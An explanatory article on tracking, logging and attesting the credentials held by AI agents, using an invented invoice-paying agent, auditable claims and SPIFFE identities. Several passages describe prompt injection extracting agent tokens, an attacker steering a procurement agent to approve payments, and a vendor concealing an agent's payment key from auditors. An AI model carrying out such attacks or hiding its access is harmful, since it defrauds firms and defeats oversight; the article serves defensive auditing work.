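# Tamper-evident logging and attestation of credentials issued to AI agents

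## Credentials, issuers and why an agent's holdings are hard to see

Tamper-evident logging and attestation of agent credentials provide a checkable record of what an AI agent can access. An agent acts on other systems by presenting credentials, which are data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a certificate, an access token, a key or a password. A tamper-evident log lets readers detect later changes to its entries. In attestation, a service checks evidence of what software is running and where before it issues or accepts a credential. Both techniques are older than AI agents, but agents make them more pressing because companies now give access to mail, ledgers and bank accounts to software whose actions programmers did not specify in advance.

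### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. The harness is the program that runs the model and connects it to other systems. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state. The tools are whatever the harness can call, such as a search function, a payment service or sometimes another agent.

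*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together in a loop. The harness sends the model the context so far, which may include the user's request, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The model's output selects a tool, and the harness calls it and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until either the model's output or the harness's own logic ends the task. The text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims (the AIMS draft).

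In this arrangement the harness, or a service behind it, presents the credentials, and the model should never see them. Kasselman and colleagues require this because a model with access to a password could use it, expose it, or disclose it under prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads).

### An agent that pays invoices

In an invented example, a firm's agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, checks each one against the purchase orders in the accounting system, and posts the payment to the bank. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber security agencies, includes a similar scenario about a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. The invoice agent needs five credentials.

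| Credential | Issuer | Relying party | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate and its private key | The firm's certificate authority | The firm's authorization server | Memory of the harness |
| Mailbox token | The firm's authorization server | Mail service | Memory of the harness |
| Ledger token | The firm's authorization server | Accounting system | Memory of the harness |
| Payment key | The bank | The bank's payment service | A vault, plus a copy in an old configuration file |
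| Model key | The model provider | The model provider | A setting in the harness's container |

The issuer is the service that creates and signs a credential, and the relying party is the system that receives it and decides whether to accept it. The operator is the firm that runs the agent. At start-up, the certificate authority gives the harness a certificate. The harness presents the certificate to the authorization server and receives access tokens, following OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access. Each token has a scope, a stated limit on what it permits, such as reading one mailbox or reading purchase orders.

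The bank and the model provider use simpler credentials. Each generated an API key, a long random string with no signature, when an employee opened the account. Neither key passed through an issuer that the firm runs.

Who can copy a credential depends on where it is stored. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, harnesses often run in the same container (an isolated environment for running a program) as the files they work on, which puts code execution next to the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that the company's own hosted agent service began this way, with model-written code running in the same container as the tokens. To expose the tokens, a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment.

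The redesign made the tokens inaccessible from the sandbox, the separate environment where that code now runs. When the agent calls an outside tool, a proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the harness never receives the credential. For code repositories, a set-up step writes the access token into the repository's connection settings, so the agent can push and pull without handling the token.

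An agent behind such a proxy still holds the credential for an auditor's purposes, because an agent's holdings are all the credentials it can use at a given moment, whoever gave them to it. If the proxy attaches the payment key on request, the agent can pay. The proxy does not reduce the agent's holdings, but it makes the key much harder to copy and gives the operator a single place to record each use.

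### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, any change to the data gives a different one, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Credential logs need this for a mundane reason: a log full of working tokens would be a gift to a thief. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standing OAuth advice that relying parties should log a token's identifier or its hash and leave the token itself out. (This works for long random tokens. An attacker can recover a short password from its hash by hashing guesses.)

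A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature over a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody in control of the private key signed exactly that message, but not whether the message is true or whether the signer left out other messages.

A certificate is a signed statement by an issuer that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. A stolen certificate is useless on its own, because the relying party also requires proof that the presenter controls the private key. In mutual TLS, a common way of securing a connection, both ends exchange certificates and prove that they control the matching private keys while the connection opens.

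The name in an agent's certificate usually identifies only a running program. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of the running process from that of the trained model, of the configured agent (its system prompt and tools), and of the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. It says that a credential for the running process "authenticates the container and not the content". If somebody rewrote the invoice agent's system prompt overnight, every relying party would still accept the agent in the morning, unless the issuer checked the prompt before renewing the certificate.

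Access tokens come in two kinds. A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy of it. The payment key works the same way, and Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity because such a key is not cryptographically bound to its user, conveys no identity, is usually long-lived and is hard to replace. A key-bound token works only with proof of possession of a particular private key, so the harness sends the token with a fresh signature over details of the request. One format for this proof in the draft, the workload proof token, specifies the service it is for, when it expires and which identity token it belongs to. It also includes a unique identifier so that the relying party can detect a replay.

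Suppose the invoice agent's mailbox token is a bearer token and its ledger token is key-bound. If both leak into a crash report, anyone who reads the report can open the mailbox until the token expires, but cannot use the ledger token without the agent's private key. Key-binding does not protect the ledger if a thief copies the private key from a file, or if an attacker steers the agent, which can already use the key. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the second case as the confused deputy pattern, in which a low-privileged user manipulates a high-privileged agent into doing what the user could not do directly.

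### Why holdings matter

An agent's access can grow while its budget and computing power stay fixed. Anyone trying to limit an agent's reach will probably think of those two first, because they are easy to meter. Suppose a clerk, tired of handling exceptions by hand, pastes the treasury team's payment key into a ticket that the invoice agent reads. The agent can now pay out of a second account, although it still runs on the same server and costs the same per day.

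Extra access can also provide more of the metered resources. Anthropic warns that an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. The company calls narrow scoping an obvious mitigation but does not want to rely on it, because limiting a token's scope means assuming what the model cannot do with that token, and models keep getting more capable.

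An agent's access tends to grow gradually and unremarkably. In the Australian Signals Directorate scenario, the organisation grants the procurement agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate throughout because every action ran under a trusted identity. The scenario is constructed, so it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen. It does show that an accurate log is of little use if nobody has kept track of what the identity in it can access.

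Shared credentials make an agent's holdings harder to track. Otsuka and colleagues cite second-hand figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. These figures deserve some caution, but even half that rate of sharing would leave many keys that nobody can tie to one agent.

### Issued, held and used

"What access does the agent have?" combines three questions: which credentials issuers gave the agent, which it can use now, and which it has presented and to whom. For the invoice agent, the answers diverge within a morning.

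Suppose the mailbox token expired at ten o'clock. One invoice arrived at the top of a long email thread in which a supplier had typed the password to its customer portal. The agent has a web tool that could log in to that portal. The situation at noon is as follows:

| Credential | On the firm's issuance list | Usable at noon | Presented that morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
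| Mailbox token | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ledger token | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model key | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier portal password | No | Yes | No |

An auditor with a complete and accurate copy of the issuance list would learn only what is in the second column. The list includes a dead token that the agent can no longer use and omits three live credentials, including the payment key. The bank's own list records that a key was issued to the firm, but the bank cannot tell which of the firm's programs uses it. The issuance list also leaves out the oddest event of the morning, when the agent used the payment key without ever presenting the ledger token and so paid somebody without looking at the purchase orders.

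The held column is the hardest to fill in because holding a credential is a state, while issuance and use are events that each happen at a service that can record them. When a bearer token is copied into a file or a password arrives in an email, no issuer or relying party takes part. The operator should search vaults, configuration files and environment settings for strings that look like keys, but a password within the text of a supplier's message looks like any other word.

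An agent's configuration is also a poor substitute for a record of its use. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. In Zhao's example, an agent's tool list permits email to any address but doesn't show what the agent sent in March.

Records of use can also leave it unclear who acted, as another stage of the same example shows. The agent's signed log verifies and contains three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a path that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until a further record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. The same problem arises if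 a nightly batch job also uses the invoice agent's payment key, because the bank would see valid payments but could not tell which program made them.

The supplier's password is even harder to see. Nobody issued it to the agent and the agent has not used it, so it appears in neither the record of issuance nor the record of use. Legal duties to keep logs do not solve this by themselves. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events but does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

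To build a better account of an agent's credentials, the operator first writes down what the agent may hold and which records will test that statement, before any log exists. The agent then needs an identity that other systems can verify, and SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs, is the most mature basis for one. The next step is to use short-lived tokens with narrow scopes, since a token that expires within the hour keeps the record of what was issued close to what the agent holds. Once all issuance runs through services the operator controls, those services can write each credential into an append-only log, and other parties can check that the log has not been tampered with and that someone reads it. Hardware can tie the private keys to an attested machine, which makes them much harder to copy. These steps cover only credentials that come through the issuing system. Credentials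 that people hand over, or that the agent finds, need separate treatment, and an operator would notice a payment key missing from every list by matching issuance against use. The last step is to judge what the records can and cannot establish, taking into account cases like the portal password.

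## Stating what an agent may hold and which records will test it

A firm tells customers very little when it says "our agent has limited access", because almost any agent is locked out of something and nobody could say which record would prove the claim false. The operator should settle on more precise wording before building any logs, since the wording determines which logs are needed.

### What makes a claim checkable

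Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when the auditor can obtain the required records and the claim specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The operator and the auditor settle all this before anyone reads a log, so neither can adjust the test to fit the evidence. The idea comes from professional auditing. Under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job.

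An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in some period complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao's constructed email example illustrates the verdicts. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each external email with an attachment before it is sent. The approval must be a grant on the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email in March, the agent's log, the server's log and the mail gateway's log all matched, so it met the policy. For another, the agent had logged only a click on a confirmation in its own chat window. The gateway had delivered that email,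 but the server's log held no matching grant, so it alone contradicted the claim for the whole month.

That finding holds only if the server's log is complete, because the violation is a missing entry. The case includes a third email, but the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration. A grant may or may not have existed, so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

A single bad action can contradict a claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every action, including evidence that there were no others. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that the agent's own log can never provide that evidence.

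### A credential claim in full

Zhao's definition is about actions, so an operator who wants to apply it to access has to restate the claim in terms of issuing and presenting credentials. The restated claim for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Our invoice agent has limited access." |
| Policy and version | Access policy A-1, version 3. The agent may receive and present only its own certificate, tokens to read the invoice mailbox, tokens to read purchase orders, the model key, and the payment key for payments up to £10,000. Any other credential breaks the policy, whoever supplied it. |
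| Actions and period | Each issuance of a credential to the agent and each presentation of a credential by it, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Issuance records (certificate authority and authorization server); records of use (mail service, accounting system, bank, model provider); a record of all outbound connections (a network gateway that the agent cannot bypass) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if an authentic record shows the agent receiving or presenting a credential outside A-1, or paying more than the limit. Supported if the records are complete for March and every issuance, connection and payment fits A-1. Otherwise undecidable. |
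| Out of reach | Credentials that the agent had but never presented |

Suppose the agent logged in to the supplier's portal on 12 March with the password from the email thread. The gateway's record shows a connection to the portal, but because the traffic is encrypted, it does not show whether the agent sent a password or only opened the front page. The claim cannot be decided until the supplier produces its own login record, which contradicts it.

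If the agent never logs in, the records could still support the same claim even though the agent had a working password all month. The operator can partly fill this gap with a separate claim about a single moment, for example that at noon on 31 March a search of the vault, the harness's settings and the agent's working files found no credential outside A-1. That claim can also be checked, but it covers only the places searched and the kinds of credential the search tool recognises, and the operator should state these limits in the published claim.

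Another weakness of the worksheet, which no record can fix, is that A-1 could list too many credentials. If it listed five hundred, the agent could comply perfectly and still have access to most of the firm. ISAE 3000's question about suitable criteria applies here, so somebody has to judge whether the list is short enough before testing compliance with it, and that requires a way to count.

### Direct and reachable holdings

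Direct holdings are the credentials that an agent can use at once, including any that a proxy attaches for it. Reachable holdings are the direct ones plus whatever they can obtain, plus whatever those further credentials can obtain, and so on until nothing new turns up. Written as a procedure:

- R(0) = the direct holdings
- R(n+1) = R(n) together with every credential that a holder of R(n) could obtain
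- stop when R(n+1) = R(n)

Suppose an agent has three credentials, one of which lets it assume four cloud roles. A role is a named set of permissions that a program takes on by presenting an accepted credential. One of these roles can open a store of 25 secrets. If none of the secrets opens anything further, the agent has 3 direct holdings and 32 reachable ones (3 credentials, 4 roles and 25 secrets). A report that the agent "has three credentials" would be true but would understate its access by a factor of more than ten.

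The map is more useful than the total because it shows which removals would most reduce what the agent can reach. If the firm removes the role's permission to open the store, reachable holdings fall from 32 to 7, but revoking one of the two credentials that give access to nothing else reduces them only to 31.

Standard practice for agents includes creating such paths deliberately. Kasselman and colleagues let an agent exchange its primary credential, which proves its identity, for secondary credentials that older or proprietary systems accept. Otsuka and colleagues describe a commercial example in HashiCorp's secret store, Vault. Since version 1.21, an agent can exchange its identity document directly for a Vault token and then retrieve secrets. This usefully removes a stored password, but an auditor who counts the identity document as one credential misses the token and all the secrets the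 agent can obtain with it.

Logs alone rarely show these paths. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing auditing mechanisms often capture isolated system events. A log entry for a role assumption shows one step the agent took, but the reachable count also includes the steps it could have taken. The operator has to map these paths from configuration: which credentials can assume which roles, which roles can read which stores, and which token services accept which identities.

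In some exchanges, an authorization server may refuse a request for broad access until the user approves it on a phone. Counting such a credential as freely reachable would be misleading, but leaving it out would assume that the user never approves without reading. The safest course is to report two totals, one for what the agent can obtain alone and one for what it can obtain with a person's approval.

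Either total is a minimum, because the store lists its secrets by name and the firm may no longer know what an old one gives access to. If a secret turns out to be an administrator's key that can create new accounts, the count has no fixed limit, and the operator should record the power to create credentials as a separate permission.

### Tokens, hours and severity

The number of tokens issued to an agent doesn't measure how much access it has, though issuers already count them. An agent that reads a mailbox all day on five-minute tokens receives 288 of them (24 hours × 12 an hour), all for continuous access to the same mailbox with the same scope. If the harness renews each token a minute early, the total rises to 360 but the access doesn't change. If the operator switches to a single day-long token, the total drops to one. The agent can still do the same things, but a thief who copies the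 token has up to a day to use it instead of five minutes. An operator whose target is a lower token count would be rewarded for making the system less safe.

A better method groups tokens by agent, relying party and scope, merges overlapping periods of validity, and adds up the time. Both the 288 short tokens and the single long one then count as 24 hours of mailbox access. However, an agent that requests three five-minute mailbox tokens in a day holds one for only 15 minutes, even if it could have obtained one from the issuer at any moment that day. The operator should report both how long the agent held a token and how long it could have obtained one.

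Counts and hours don't distinguish a payment key from a login for the staff canteen menu, but severity does. Severity has no natural unit, so a workable scheme sorts permissions into classes: reading data, changing data that somebody can restore, doing what nobody can undo (such as paying a stranger), and creating credentials or changing permissions. The scheme can also reflect which actions need approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI guidance that bars agents from some actions entirely and requires a person to reauthorise others.

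| Measure | Example | What it is good for | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens issued | 288 a day | Load on the issuer and its chances to refuse | Rises as lifetimes get shorter |
| Direct holdings | 3 | What the agent can use immediately | Falls when ten keys move into a store that one key opens |
| Reachable holdings | 32 | How far access spreads along known paths | Treats a menu login and a payment key alike |
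| Hours of access | 24 a day | How long a misuse could go on | Ignores how much harm one minute can do |
| Severity | Can make payments | The worst single action | Depends on who draws the classes |

It is more informative to count the credentials an agent can reach by severity and state the hours when they can be used: of 32 credentials, 28 can only read, 3 can change records and 1 can pay, at any hour of the day. Adding them up into one score would be a mistake, because enough harmless logins would eventually outweigh a payment key.

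Automatic rating of excess access does not yet look dependable, at least from configuration alone. Zhao reports results from CatchBench, a benchmark that scores methods for flagging agent configurations that grant more privilege than the task needs. It includes 1,187 configurations from six sources. The scores use F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Five rules based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, together scored 0.654, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules did slightly worse than flagging everything on two of the six sources. Their best result, 0.961, probably reflects how somebody assembled the data, because a rule that reads only the order of the declarations scored 1.000 on the same source. A person who knows the systems should assign the severity classes, starting with every credential that can pay, delete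 or create other credentials.

### What current rules ask for

The EU AI Act is the only binding instrument among those discussed here. According to Zhao, the Act's Article 12 logging duty for high-risk systems applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, under an amending regulation of July 2026. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. Recruitment is an Annex III use, while an agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside the duty. The technical detail is also unsettled. In September 2026, the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

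The AIMS draft is more specific about agents. It requires deployments to keep durable, tamper-evident audit records, and Kasselman and colleagues, in the July 2026 text, list seven things that audit events must record at a minimum:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system that delegated authority to it, if there is one
- the resource or tool it is accessing
- the action it requested and the authorization decision
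- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any risk state or assessment of the agent's software and surroundings that influenced the decision
- any remediation or revocation, with its cause

The working group's September version keeps the tamper-evidence requirement and, by Zhao's count, still has seven minimum fields. None of them lists the credentials an agent holds. Each field describes an event, so a credential the agent never uses does not appear even in a fully compliant log. The fields also omit the arguments that determine an action's effect. A compliant record could show that the invoice agent requested a payment and that the bank's service allowed it, without showing the payee or the amount.

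The draft sets no format for the records, though *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes signed ones. The draft also leaves the policy and the compliance criteria to each deployment, and requires only that the policy be versioned and reviewable. A capitalised MUST in such a document binds people who choose to implement it but creates no legal duty. A buyer can create one by writing the requirement into a contract, which should also list the credentials the agent may hold.

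Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described a concept paper that NIST's cybersecurity centre had published in February. The paper names five areas of focus: authenticating agents, authorising each request without assuming trust, preventing parties from later denying their actions, controlling prompt injection, and governance. It gives no guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, also in February, and the United States had no federal law on AI identity. A separate NIST draft from July 2026 offers templates for public documentation of AI, but Zhao points out that it covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. The templates therefore have no defined field for approval gates or credentials.

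The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closest to the right vocabulary. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. One of them, traceable identity, combines a unique, verifiable identifier with credentials that are "positively scoped, time-limited, and non-transferable by the agent". Those three properties would make a good opening line for policy A-1. The principle also covers agents that outlive the user session that authorised them, a case that access policies tend to omit. Casper and colleagues want the organisation to decide in advance whether such an agent's credentials expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation.

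The same report assigns tamper-evidence and log protection to the deployer, the party that puts the agent to work. None of this is binding, since the report describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It also acknowledges that least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its current task needs, is not yet an enforceable regulation.

### When the operator has reason to hide access

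All of these documents work best when the operator wants to know what its agents hold, and some operators will not want to know. Consider a vendor that has told its customers that its support agent cannot move money, although its engineers gave the agent a payment key last spring to clear a backlog of refunds. The vendor writes the access policy, runs the issuer, stores the logs and, under the AIMS draft, sets the retention period. It could comply with every requirement on the list without mentioning the key.

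A rule must first add a record-keeper outside the firm. In Zhao's email case, the authorization server and the mail gateway count as independent because other teams run them. That is a reasonable safeguard against a careless agent team, but those teams all work for the firm, which has something to hide. For payments and other serious actions, the rule should require the relying party, here the bank, to record each use of a credential and send the record directly to the auditor. It should also require a separate credential for each agent, so that the bank's record shows which agent paid. Zhao warns that a second record creates privacy risks and should contain only the fields that the decision rule needs.

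It would also help to have the operator sign a declaration listing every agent and every issuer, secret store and outside account that its agents can reach. The signature wouldn't prove that the list is complete, but it would make an undeclared payment key a violation as soon as anyone found it. A vendor that had promised only "limited access" could dismiss the same discovery. The rule should also define reach to include whatever an agent can make another program do. Otherwise the vendor could move the payment key to a small helper service, let the agent send it requests, and truthfully declare that the agent has no such key.

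Losing records should carry a penalty. Zhao reports a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict, and leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence. This is fair between honest parties, but it makes losing the log the best option for a vendor with something to hide, because "undecidable" is a much better result than "contradicted". A rule could penalise the loss itself, whatever the log would have shown. This would be hard on small firms with bad luck and no dedicated security staff, so the rule should also require firms to lodge a copy elsewhere, which makes accidental loss rare and deliberate loss difficult.

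The auditor also needs to be independent, a subject Zhao sets aside. A vendor that selects, pays and schedules its own auditor will tidy the system before the agreed day. A rule should let someone other than the vendor appoint the auditor and choose when to search vaults and configuration files.

These measures would still miss an account that the vendor opened under another name with a provider the rule doesn't cover, because no relying party would send the auditor a record of it. The auditor's best chance of finding it may be the vendor's financial records, since somebody has to pay the provider's bill, or an engineer who remembers the refund backlog and is free to talk about it.

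## Giving each agent a verifiable identity with SPIFFE

Every record used to test a policy like A-1 must name the agent it concerns, and the name is of little use if another program can claim it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that lets a program prove its identity without a stored password. Somebody would have to put such a password on the machine, and anyone who copied the disk could then impersonate the program. Under SPIFFE, a program starts with no secret and receives an identity based on what its environment reports about it. SPIFFE is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure software, and SPIRE is its reference implementation.

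### From no secret to a signed identity

In SPIFFE, a workload is a piece of software with a single purpose and a particular configuration, and it may run as many copies. A SPIFFE ID is a workload's name. The invoice agent's could be:

`spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent`

Here `prod.example.com` is the trust domain, the group of workloads whose identity documents other programs verify against the same root keys. SPIFFE advises separate trust domains for environments with different security practices, so the firm's test lab should not share one with production. Anyone can type a SPIFFE ID, so an agent proves its identity with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which contains one SPIFFE ID and the signature of an authority in the trust domain.

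SPIRE consists of a central server, which keeps the signing keys, and a helper program on each machine. SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", although it has nothing to do with AI, so "node agent" is a safer term (a node is a machine). An administrator first adds a registration entry to the server:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent` | The name to issue |
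| Parent ID | `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance-servers` | The machines that may hand it out |
| Selector | `unix:uid:1207` | The process runs under the harness's own user account |
| Selector | `unix:path:/opt/invoice-agent/harness` | The process started from this file |

Selectors are properties that a process must have to receive the name. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows an identity from the server's start-up to its delivery, with a machine in Amazon's cloud as the example. For the invoice agent, the steps are:

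1. The server starts and creates a certificate signed with its own key, unless the firm has connected it to an existing certificate authority.
2. The node agent starts on a finance machine, obtains a document from the cloud provider that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
3. The server checks the document with the provider, looks up further facts such as the machine's tags, and issues the node agent an SVID of its own. This is node attestation.
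4. The node agent uses that SVID to fetch the registration entries meant for its machine. A node agent on the canteen's server would not receive the invoice agent's entry.
5. For each entry, the node agent generates a private key, asks the server to sign a matching certificate, and stores the result in a cache.
6. The harness starts and calls the Workload API, an interface that is available only on the same machine. It presents no password and does not need to know its own name.
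7. The node agent asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling and looks up that process's properties. This is workload attestation.
8. The properties match the entry, so the node agent gives the harness the SVID and its private key.

The keys and certificates are short-lived, and the harness can collect new ones before the old ones expire. Kasselman and colleagues also treat renewal as a chance to reassess the agent and its environment. The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which attributes the credential includes, and how long it lasts.

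The harness starts with no secret, but the machine sometimes needs one. When no cloud provider can vouch for the machine, the SPIRE server can generate a join token, a one-time password that expires as soon as a node agent uses it. If a thief uses the token first, the thief's machine joins the trust domain and the real machine's attempt fails. That failure is the only warning of the theft, and an administrator who simply generates another token will miss it. A key in a security chip is stronger evidence of the machine's identity. The node agent also needs an authentic copy of the server's certificate in advance, or it could connect to an impostor.

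The node agent obtains the certificate before the harness requests it and holds it in the cache from step 5, so the server's records can show a certificate issued to a machine where the invoice agent never ran. The operator can tell whether a process collected the certificate only if the node agent also records each delivery.

### Certificate, bearer token or key-bound token

An SVID can take three forms. One is the X.509-SVID, a certificate of the kind used in mutual TLS. Another is the JWT-SVID, a signed JSON Web Token, which is a short text that the agent attaches to a request. According to Teleport's *Introduction to SPIFFE*, the SPIFFE ID is in the certificate's list of alternative names or the token's `sub` (subject) field.

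SPIFFE's core specification, *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, also lists the WIT-SVID. Its format comes from the key-bound Workload Identity Token of the IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group.

| Form | Bearer token? | How the agent proves it has the key | Works through a proxy that reads requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509-SVID | No | While the TLS connection opens | No, because the connection ends at the proxy |
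| JWT-SVID | Yes | It doesn't | Yes |
| WIT-SVID | No | By signing a proof for each request | Yes |

SPIFFE recommends the X.509 form whenever possible, because an attacker can replay a stolen token. The exception is a system with a proxy or load balancer between the two programs. If the invoice agent reaches the accounting system through such a proxy, its certificate reaches only the proxy, which opens a second connection under its own name. The accounting system's log would then attribute every agent's requests to the proxy.

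A WIT-SVID avoids this because the agent sends the proof with the request. The agent can attach a workload proof token or sign parts of the HTTP request itself, including the method, a digest of the content and the identity token. An accounting system that kept these signed requests could later show which agent made each request and what it asked for. Kasselman and colleagues warn that such a proof is not tied to the connection, so the relying party must still guard against replay. The relying party must also require the proof, because if it accepts the identity token alone, the token works as a bearer token.

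The WIT form is also less settled. According to the IETF notes from the WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting, the credential format and the workload proof token were both unfinished, and the goal was to complete them by the next meeting. A firm building a system now would do best to use X.509-SVIDs on direct connections and keep JWT-SVIDs, with lifetimes of a few minutes, for places where a proxy prevents a direct connection.

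### Deciding what gets a name

Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, a general format for workload names that includes SPIFFE IDs. That leaves open what counts as one agent. Rosomakho and Salowey (2026), in *Workload Identifier*, leave the choice to the issuer and give sample names for a role, for a single running copy, and for a particular piece of code. For the invoice agent, the options look like this:

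| What gets the name | Example path | What a log can then show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | `/finance/invoice-agent` | Which service acted | All copies look alike |
| Running copy | `/finance/invoice-agent/copy/07` | Which copy acted | Names come and go as copies restart |
| Session | `/finance/invoice-agent/session/9f2c` | Which conversation led to the action | Sessions may share a process |
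| Task | `/finance/invoice-agent/task/48213` | Which invoice led to the action | Tasks may share a process, and there are thousands a day |
| Code or model version | `/finance/invoice-agent/sha256/c41d` (shortened) | Which build acted | A hosted model is not part of the build |

SPIRE is poorly suited to naming individual sessions and tasks because its workload attestation examines processes. If one harness process handles forty conversations, the kernel reports the same user account and file path for all of them. The operator could run each conversation in a separate container, which is worth doing anyway when the conversations belong to different customers. Otherwise, it is simpler to put the session and task numbers in the access tokens and logs.

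A name based on a code hash changes with every release, and every access rule that uses the name has to change too. A hash of the harness would also miss the changes that matter most in an agent, such as changes to a model that runs at a provider or to a system prompt that the harness downloads after starting. The operator should record the versions of these components beside the name. Kasselman and colleagues allow credentials to carry additional attributes.

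Copies of an agent read different documents, and what each one reads affects what it does next. Separate names therefore matter more for them than for copies of a web server, which all do the same thing with the same request and can often share a name with little harm. Suppose twenty copies of the invoice agent share one name and each normally reads 150 purchase orders a day. On 12 March, malicious instructions in an invoice cause one copy to read 400 more. The accounting system's log shows 3,400 reads instead of 3,000, a 13% rise that could be mistaken for a busy day. If each copy had its own name, the log would show one copy with 550 reads, nearly four times its usual number.

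Because all twenty copies share a name, the auditor also cannot tell which one went wrong, and the firm cannot block the name without stopping them all. If the extra reads came from a thief who had copied a private key, they would look like the work of another copy. Network addresses might help identify the source, unless all the copies connect through one gateway.

Certificate serial numbers may not tell copies of an agent apart either, because two copies on one machine that match the same registration entry receive the same SVID from the node agent's cache. To separate them, the firm has to register each copy with a distinguishing property, such as its own user account. Containers that an orchestrator starts from one template will probably have no such property until somebody adds one.

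Giving each running copy its own name is worth the extra work for most agents that can make payments or change records. The firm's access rules must then cover every copy. A rule could accept any name beginning with `/finance/invoice-agent/copy/`, but Rosomakho and Salowey warn that prefix matching can authorise the wrong workloads and should be used only where policy explicitly allows it. The firm should therefore reserve that prefix for invoice agents and have the relying party check the trust domain as well. Rosomakho and Salowey would let copies share a name when the operator intends to treat them as one workload, including in audits.

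Names also need managing after an agent is retired. Rosomakho and Salowey caution that reusing an old name for an unrelated workload can confuse audit trails and give the new workload the old one's privileges. In a review of the AIMS draft, WIMSE participant Yaron Sheffer wanted it to cover the end of an agent's life and specify how long, and in which registry, the agent's identifier should remain available to investigators. The review is reproduced in Bu's *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth* (2026), a reply on the WIMSE mailing list. The July text still describes only initial issuance and renewal. Operators should keep retired names at least as long as the logs that mention them.

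### Is an agent just another workload?

The AIMS draft classifies agents as workloads with the same needs as any other service: a name, a credential that proves it, a way to deliver and renew that credential, and rules about what the agent may do. Pieter Kasselman made this case to the WIMSE group in June 2026, arguing that AI is software and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols under the illusion that everything is new (IETF minutes, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). The draft therefore combines existing standards instead of defining a protocol, and looks for gaps that later work could fill.

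There is a good practical argument for reusing SPIFFE and OAuth. Many security teams already run them and know how they fail, while a new protocol for agents would have flaws that nobody had found yet. The objections concern information that a workload's name leaves out.

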